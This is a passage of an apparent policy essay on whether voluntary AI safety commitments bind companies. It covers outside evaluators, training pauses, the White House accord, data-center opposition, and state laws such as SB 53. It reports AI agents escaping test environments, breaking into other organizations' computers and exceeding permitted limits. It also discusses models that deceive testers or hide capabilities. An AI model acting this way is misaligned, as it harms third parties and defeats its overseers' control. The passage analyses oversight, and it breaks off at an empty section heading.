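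OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the July attack, two employees of METR and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first got two days on site and later returned twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

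Six days is short compared with the two weeks INPO's teams spent on a routine inspection of a nuclear plant. Still, OpenAI let the investigators in when no law required it to, and they published findings that embarrassed the company. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of every serious incident, and to be able to run the models involved and study how the company trained them.

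### The pauses

The companies also stopped some of their work. In August, OpenAI put a two-week pause on part of its reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended riskier types of training for several weeks.

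The broadest pause followed in September, when OpenAI said it would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with software tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the agent that got past its internet limits on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to the probing of government websites. A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do.

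These decisions count in the companies' favor. Halting work on the best models is expensive when competitors are close, and nobody outside OpenAI ordered it to stop. Altman promised at Dreamforce to slow down or stop if safety fell behind, and OpenAI stopped within ten days. It gave up the revenue from a finished product, which is evidence that the promise was not empty.

OpenAI may have had other reasons for the pauses. It was under investigation by then, and a model that ignores its limits is a poor product. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed. The pauses also came after agents had reached other people's systems, except for the shelved release, which prevented a problem from reaching customers.

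The companies alone decided when each pause would end. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 because it judged its safeguards good enough. It said it would end the September pause once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it did not name an outside body that had to agree or a test result that would decide the question. The September 20 incident came about three weeks after the August restart, though it may have involved a different run. An outside judge might have approved the restart too, but a judge with no stake in the schedule would at least have had to give reasons that others could examine.

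### The pledge to admit evaluators

On September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic to something closer to outside oversight. In the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

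Gyges thinks the comparison with banking is badly wrong, because bank supervisors work for a public authority, while Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. He also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. That would trouble anyone who holds METR to the rules for financial auditors. But few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and most of those people know each other.

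The companies then had to agree on terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026), two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that as of October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors.

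Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

While the terms were still under discussion, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account. Either way, evaluators learn less if employees think that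 talking to them could get them fired.

### What Anthropic carried out

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy, as did the auditors in Gujarat, who were chosen and paid by the plants they audited.

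On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks. Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR meets this standard more clearly than Accenture does.

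METR published a long study of Anthropic three weeks later. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work began well before the September pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). The study is still the best available example of what close access can produce. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff.

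They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times as fast. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems doing AI research. Outsiders could not have established this from public information, because much of the evidence came from unreleased Anthropic models.

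They cannot easily check it now, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing a guide to faster progress would increase the risks METR was worried about.

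His argument is reasonable, but it would also suit a company that only wanted to protect its lead. METR could say that there were redactions, list what kind of evidence was missing, and freely share its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which they would not know from a company's own report.

The same day, METR disagreed with Anthropic on a point that mattered for the company's own policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of faster AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the study, went further and said the models appeared to have crossed it.

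Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis, including how it measured up against its policy. METR's finding did not oblige it to do anything more, because METR, unlike the regulator in Gujarat, can only publish its opinion. Still, the policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to pause also introduced the risk reports that METR reviewed to form that opinion, which gave outsiders more to criticize.

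### What OpenAI carried out

OpenAI announced its program on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and the terms differ widely.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who run them, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on later models. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

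Transluce agreed to spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. OpenAI had to approve Transluce's staff and decides any request for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) says that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

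METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the access it gets. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR proposed in October. Goodfire's work involves studying what happens inside a model as it trains, and is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this work looks more like contract work than evaluation.

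Altman had promised "employee-like access", but several researchers said the program fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, observed in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. Only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule makes the program least useful to an employee who wants to report something the company would rather keep quiet.

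OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce has agreed in principle to a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the program because OpenAI set it up without being forced to, and he thought highly of the organizations it chose. But he noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its obligations under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

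Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it wants more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The prospect of more access can give an unpaid evaluator a reason to be lenient, just as the prospect of future business can for a paid auditor, and that access may matter a great deal to people who believe the work is important. Transluce has some protection from this pressure because it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation.

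Any verdict in December 2026 is limited, because Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027 and Apollo's four months run into March at the earliest. By December, Anthropic had begun to give METR the kind of access it had promised, and OpenAI had begun a smaller program than the one Altman promised.

### The White House accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the company's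 board reviews the results and enforces any repairs.

In principle, the accord goes further than the 2023 commitments, which had no verification mechanism. But it is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". The final layer of oversight is the company's own board, which answers to shareholders and can be slow to discipline managers, as Rio Tinto's was after Juukan Gorge.

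At first the accord had no timetable. Officials met the signers on December 3 and agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will implement its monitoring. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor might be expected to use, which each company writes itself.

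### Scores on the five-part test

The table applies the five conditions to each commitment as it stood in early December 2026. The row on Anthropic's pause covers the pledge before the company dropped it.

| Commitment | Outside standard | Information the company does not control | Independent judge | Consequence the company cannot waive | No exit at will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Partly. The text was public but vague. | No | No | No | No |
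| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No. Each company set its own thresholds. | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023–2026 | No | No | No | No | No. Anthropic withdrew it. |
| Training pauses, 2026 | No | No | No | No | No. The companies chose when to resume. |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | Partly. METR has wide access, with redactions. | Partly. METR is more independent than Accenture. | No | No |
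| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | Partly. OpenAI approves access and staff. | Partly. Transluce is unpaid, but OpenAI chose it. | No | No. The pilots are short, and OpenAI decides on wider access. |
| White House accord, 2026 | No. Companies write the standards. | Not yet | Partly, once companies hire auditors | No | No |

The 2023 commitments get only partial credit for their standard. The companies agreed the text with a government and could not quietly edit it, but they could interpret it as they pleased, and the commitments were to last only until similar regulation arrived. The "no" for consequences covers only penalties for breaking the commitments themselves. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of several of the companies in the autumn, and California has its lawsuit, but both rely on law that applies whether or not a company signed anything.

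The scores for evaluators are the most likely to change. OpenAI could grant the access that Altman described, and Anthropic could let METR publish more of its evidence. Either company could also end the arrangement after a report it disliked, and the evaluators could not force it to continue.

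## Which AI risks public disapproval can reach

Evaluators can publish their findings, but someone else has to act on them. Public anger is one possible source of pressure, and some executives worry about it. In January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in Davos that AI companies would "quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy if AI did not improve health, education, public services and business, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers 'to get to a point'* (2026).

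Nadella came closer to the language of the social license than Altman did at Dreamforce. But Nadella's warning was about whether AI is useful enough to justify the energy it consumes, not whether the models are safe. By that standard, an AI system that helped hospitals but had a dangerous hidden flaw would keep its social license.

### Neighbors and data centers

Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, are much like pulp mills in that they stay in one place and people nearby can hear them, see them and worry about their water use. Opponents also blame data centers for higher electricity bills.

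Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, counts the data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 in the first three months of 2026, worth about $130 billion. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) puts the total for all of 2025 at roughly $156 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 during the first quarter of 2026. Fewer projects were blocked or delayed in the second quarter, at least 45 worth $68 billion.

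Another firm, Relae, counts only cancellations and found 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally denied seven of the projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Most of the cancellations therefore depended on a local government's legal power to refuse.

These figures overstate what companies have lost. A company can build a delayed project later, or build a canceled one elsewhere. Data Center Watch also sells detailed research on the opposition it counts. Satellite images better show the effect on construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) estimates that developers started 8.4 gigawatts of new capacity in the third quarter, 28% less than in the second but 55% more than a year before. The next month, October, was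 the second-biggest on record. About 58 gigawatts were under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating.

On November 3, local voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers and sided against the industry in all but one (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned data centers outright. Other trackers count the measures differently, but the industry won no more than a few in any count. Opponents also held two days of protests across 15 European countries, beginning the same week (The Straits Times, *The great data centre slowdown has begun*).

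### The Texas pauses

Local anger over data centers can change government policy quickly, as it did in Texas. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center that wanted to connect to the state's power grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving power for new data centers of 75 megawatts or more. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing them permits.

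At the time, ERCOT had more than 1,800 connection requests, mostly from data centers, totaling 474 gigawatts, or about five times Texas's record peak demand. Many of these projects were never likely to be built. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* notes that ERCOT later put only 204 of them, totaling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier.

Abbott lost his seat in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to halt approvals until legislators passed new rules. Less than two weeks after the election, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities. The agency resumed issuing permits, although ERCOT did not plan to report its findings until December 10, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data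 center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* reports that developers rushed to get permits before Hinojosa took office in January. Its headline overstates the change, because the National Law Review found no public sign by November 28 that the pause on grid connections had ended.

Doan, Ford and Eckhouse report in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval* that the analyst Gordon Johnson estimated Hinojosa's victory put about 13 gigawatts of planned capacity at risk. He expected projects that already had "power, permits and steel" to continue, and those with neither power nor permits to move to other states or not be built. Franks and colleagues found the same pattern in mining, where communities had the best chance of stopping a project before the company had paid to build it.

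### What the companies conceded

Two days after the election, OpenAI published what it called a National Community Compact. It promised to avoid nondisclosure agreements when negotiating data center deals, to ensure that residents did not pay for the data centers' electricity, and to use less power at times of peak demand (Bass, 2026, *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*). It also promised to publish information about noise and water use and to set goals for local hiring.

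OpenAI said it had planned the announcement before the vote. The Standard's *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters' view of data centers* reports that the company had been working on the policies since August, when opposition was already strong. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who had promised joint safety standards, called the election result "an important message that people have to listen to."

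The compact responds reasonably to neighbors' complaints, but like the odor systems that pulp mills installed, it has nothing to do with how the company tests or controls what it makes, in this case OpenAI's models. OpenAI will report on its own progress, as Responsible Care's members did, although it wants legislators to write the framework into law. If they do, the promises will no longer depend on OpenAI's goodwill.

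Amazon made a more concrete concession when it abandoned plans for four data centers in Northern Virginia after a public outcry. Virginia voters' support for data centers had fallen from 69% in 2023 to 35%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*.

### Legislators

The same election gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) counts at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had campaigned for a national moratorium on data centers. Its publisher, More Perfect Union, campaigns against large technology companies. Doan and colleagues attribute the Democrats' victory to frustration with the cost of living and the war in Iran, so it would be a mistake to credit data centers with the whole result.

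The polls also leave doubt about how much AI and data centers swayed voters, who can call an issue a major factor and still care more about something else. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* points out that data centers ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy in a Marquette poll in Wisconsin.

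Legislators can raise the cost of data centers without banning them. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, a benefit worth a projected $3.3 billion, and its senator-elect, James Talarico, wants the state to end the exemption (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause on data centers. Cleanview calculates that these states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity.

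Opposition to data centers might make AI safer indirectly. Companies need enormous computing power to train their most advanced models, so a shortage might slow the whole industry, as Amodei wanted, which would give legislators and researchers more time. But a moratorium applies to careful and careless companies alike. Because a company can't escape it by testing its models better, it has no added reason to use the extra time well. A company short of computing power might even use less of it for safety research.

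### Investors and insurers

Investors reacted to the election. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its recent peak, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). CNA's *Investors cooled on data center stocks in third quarter, filings show* (2026) reports that at least 138 funds had already sold all of their data-center stocks in the third quarter, while 119 bought some for the first time. But the total number of institutional holders barely changed, falling from 3,411 to 3,392, and the filings do not give the funds' reasons.

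AI share prices also fell worldwide that quarter, after leading executives warned that the technology could threaten human existence. The fall seems to show that investors can respond to a danger nobody has yet seen, though they may have been more worried about slower growth or new regulation. If investors sell because a chief executive wants to slow down, they penalize caution, and selling after a frank warning also gives other executives a reason to keep quiet.

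Insurers could reward careful companies with lower premiums, as the nuclear industry's insurer did. In late 2025, several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, instead asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Customers with such an exclusion must pay for those losses themselves, which may make them more careful about the AI they use. But insurers base these decisions on the claims they expect to pay, which depend far more on courts than on public opinion.

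### Staff

Employees are much better placed than the public to judge hidden risks, because some of them work with unreleased models every day. They are also hard to replace. In July 2026, AI employees wrote a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Amodei titled his call for a slower industry "We Must Pace the Frontier". The similar titles suggest that the idea had support inside the companies, but they don't show that the letter changed his mind.

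A researcher who resigns in protest can attract a lot of attention, as the one who left Anthropic that September did. But the company then has one fewer person willing to object, who might also have told the public what happened there later. Staff who stay may have to keep what they know confidential, and OpenAI's three dismissals that autumn may have made others more wary of talking to outsiders.

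### Do distrusted companies lose customers?

Public disapproval of AI does not seem to have stopped ChatGPT from gaining users. Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025, with nearly all of the increase coming by 2023. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from about 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million that October, by OpenAI's count.

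Poll results on AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. Quinnipiac's figure had risen to 55% by March 2026. These results do not show that opinion suddenly reversed, because the two polls asked different questions. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and many did, while Quinnipiac asked them to choose a side and asked about their own daily lives.

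Opinion of data centers is more consistently negative. Slade and colleagues cite Gallup's March 2026 poll, in which 70% of Americans disapproved of them. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cites a Heatmap survey, published in August, in which 75% opposed having them in their own community. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) describes a Pew survey in which six in ten adults said they would not be comfortable with a new one in their area.

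None of this prevented rapid revenue growth. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion between July and September 2026, 47% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates power of data-center opponents* (2026). In those three months, Anthropic admitted that its models had breached other organizations' computers, and a former employee's warning about human extinction went viral. Customers worldwide also leased a record 18 gigawatts of data-center capacity that quarter, according to a consultancy's estimate in TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026).

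One company's revenue over one quarter is a crude test. Anthropic's growth had slowed from the quarter before, and nobody outside the company knows whether distrust contributed. Growth this fast can also mask the effect of a boycott. If, for example, consumers provided a fifth of a company's revenue and one in ten of them cancelled in protest, the company would lose 2% of its revenue, and its quarterly growth would fall from 47% to about 44%.

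Public opinion and revenue can diverge because many buyers are businesses. A manager choosing software for a thousand employees cares about price, reliability and data security, and may never learn what those employees think of the AI industry. Only a handful of companies offer the most capable models, and a customer who distrusts them all equally has no reason to switch.

People can also dislike an industry while enjoying its products. Someone may vote against a local data center and still ask a chatbot for recipes. This is not necessarily hypocritical, since giving up the chatbot would not spare their town the noise and the power lines.

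### Sorting risks by visibility

The precaution inequality implies that disapproval works best when outsiders can notice a problem and trace it to a company. The table sorts some of the main AI risks by these two conditions.

| Risk | Can outsiders notice it? | Can they trace it to a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, water use and construction at a data center | Yes, often daily | Usually, although a partner may own the building |
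| Higher electricity bills | Yes | Only partly, because bills rise for many reasons |
| Harm to someone using a chatbot | Often, if the user or a relative speaks up | Yes, if they have a record of the conversation |
| Agents breaking into another organization's computers | Only if the target detects the attack | Sometimes, after an investigation |
| Theft of a model's weights | Rarely | Rarely, unless the company reports it |
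| An unreleased model deceiving its testers | No | Only insiders and admitted evaluators can |
| A rare, catastrophic failure | Not before it happens | Perhaps, but too late to prevent it |

Harm to chatbot users is easier to trace than harm from most industrial pollution, because a chatbot leaves a written record. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Their evidence was unusually direct, because they had found his conversations with it on his phone. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. The lawsuit threatened the company with legal liability as well as bad publicity.

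Theft of model weights is one of the risks that public disapproval can do least to reduce. Companies' low scores for protecting their weights fit the idea that they neglect what outsiders cannot see, but the scores counted only what the companies had disclosed.

Public disapproval is a weak check on the catastrophic failures that AI researchers fear most, even if everyone would notice one, because such failures are rare and the harm could far exceed what the company has to lose. The public also has no earlier, smaller harm to react to unless near misses come to light.

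### When hidden risks come to light

Near misses sometimes become public. A defender of the social license could reply that the table describes only what outsiders can see now, and that disclosures, leaks and independent evaluators can move a risk from the bottom of the table toward the top. This happened with dioxin after chemists learned to detect it.

Events in the summer of 2026 were a good test of this reply and partly supported it. After the agents' break-ins became public, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their riskiest work, and California later sued OpenAI. People who had never heard of an AI agent escaping its test environment could now object to it, and officials with real power did.

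Anthropic's customers did not react like the shoppers who boycotted chlorine-bleached paper, and its revenue figures show no sign that customers left in large numbers. The shoppers had dioxin in their own coffee filters and could buy another brand. A company that uses Claude to write software was not harmed when related models broke into somebody else's computers, and its main alternative was a product from OpenAI, which had just disclosed a larger attack.

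Voters did react that autumn, but OpenAI's promises to them were about electricity and noise. This is partly because voters could act through local governments, which have power over land and buildings. Still, the pressure with the clearest financial cost, billions of dollars in stalled construction, gave companies little reason to supervise their agents more closely.

The incidents also became public under conditions that favored disclosure. The best-known attack had a victim outside the company who noticed it and was willing to say so. If a model hides a dangerous ability during internal tests, there may be no victim to complain and nothing for a journalist to find. Outsiders then depend on staff willing to speak or on evaluators the company has agreed to admit. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over its early-warning threshold shows that evaluators can uncover something the public would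 otherwise have missed, but the finding was technical and seems unlikely to prompt public opposition.

Elected officials could connect the two kinds of pressure. After the midterms, Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). A congressional majority won partly through anger about electricity bills could use subpoenas, which legally compel people to testify or hand over documents, to get the test results of an unreleased model.

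## How law turns a voluntary commitment into a duty

Congress can subpoena an AI company to find out whether it kept a safety promise, but a subpoena does not oblige the company to keep that promise. By December 2026, several American and European laws required companies to keep such promises, though most of these laws still let the company decide what to promise.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

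Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It does not require a company to promise anything about safety, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if a company makes such a promise and misleads people about it.

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a deception case requires a statement or omission by the company that is likely to mislead a customer who acts reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what customers do, such as whether they buy the product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

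Statements of fact are the easiest to test. If a company says it monitors every experiment and its own records show that it doesn't, the FTC has good initial evidence of deception. Promises about the future are harder to test. A company that sincerely promised to pause, later changed its mind and announced the change may not have misled anybody. A claim that safety is the company's top priority is probably too vague to prove false.

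Materiality may also be hard to prove, because a firm that buys a coding assistant may not care how the developer tests unreleased models, and the people those tests put at risk may not be customers. The FTC can instead call a practice unfair, which requires no false statement. It must then show that the practice is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

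The FTC usually responds to a first violation with an order but no fine. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and accepted an order that made them legally binding. The large penalty came only in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue the year before, to settle charges that it had violated that order.

### The FTC inquiry and the state lawsuits

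The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating AI companies. Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that this was one day after the White House accord. The inquiry covers the whole industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

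On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. The agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. On October 26 it ordered Anthropic executives to testify. It had taken no formal action against either company by November 4, when Infobae published its account. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies did with what they told customers, but the agency has not said which violations it suspects.

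Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, each in their own state's courts. The suits allege that the company promoted ChatGPT as safe although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

Of these cases, California's lawsuit of November 16 comes closest to enforcing a promise about how a company develops its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies.

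California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and said it had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

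Legal powers have already produced some information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had more than 80 loss-of-control incidents. But the complaint also says that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A state can ask a judge to compel a company to disclose more, which METR cannot do.

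### Statutes that require a safety framework

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53, the AI safety law the state passed in 2025. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies whether or not a company's promises affected any customer.

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main duties apply to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, use outside assessors, protect unreleased model weights and manage risks from models they use internally.

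These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

The Seoul commitments also asked companies to publish frameworks, but nobody could fine a company for ignoring its own framework. Under SB 53, failing to comply with the framework is a violation. So is making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The state can therefore act against a company for not following its framework without proving that the failure would have mattered to a customer.

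New York's RAISE Act now closely follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, describes two ways in which New York is stricter. It gives companies less time to report incidents, and a new state office can write further rules.

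| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Which developers have the main duties? | Those with a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and revenue above $500 million | The same |
| When must they publish a report on a new model? | Before or at its release | Before or at its release |
| When must they report a critical safety incident? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
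| Who can seek penalties? | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. All but one of its categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

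OpenAI has since asked California to close part of the gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require that models be monitored, during training or testing, for conduct that could breach other organizations' systems.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026 and added a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a step from self-reported compliance to outside verification. The law sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing their results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but companies do not need an audit until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

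Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the developer has to retain the auditor. That gives the auditor the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had under the old system. The Illinois auditor also checks compliance, much of it with a framework the developer wrote itself, so an honest audit could find that the developer fully complied with a weak framework.

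### The European route

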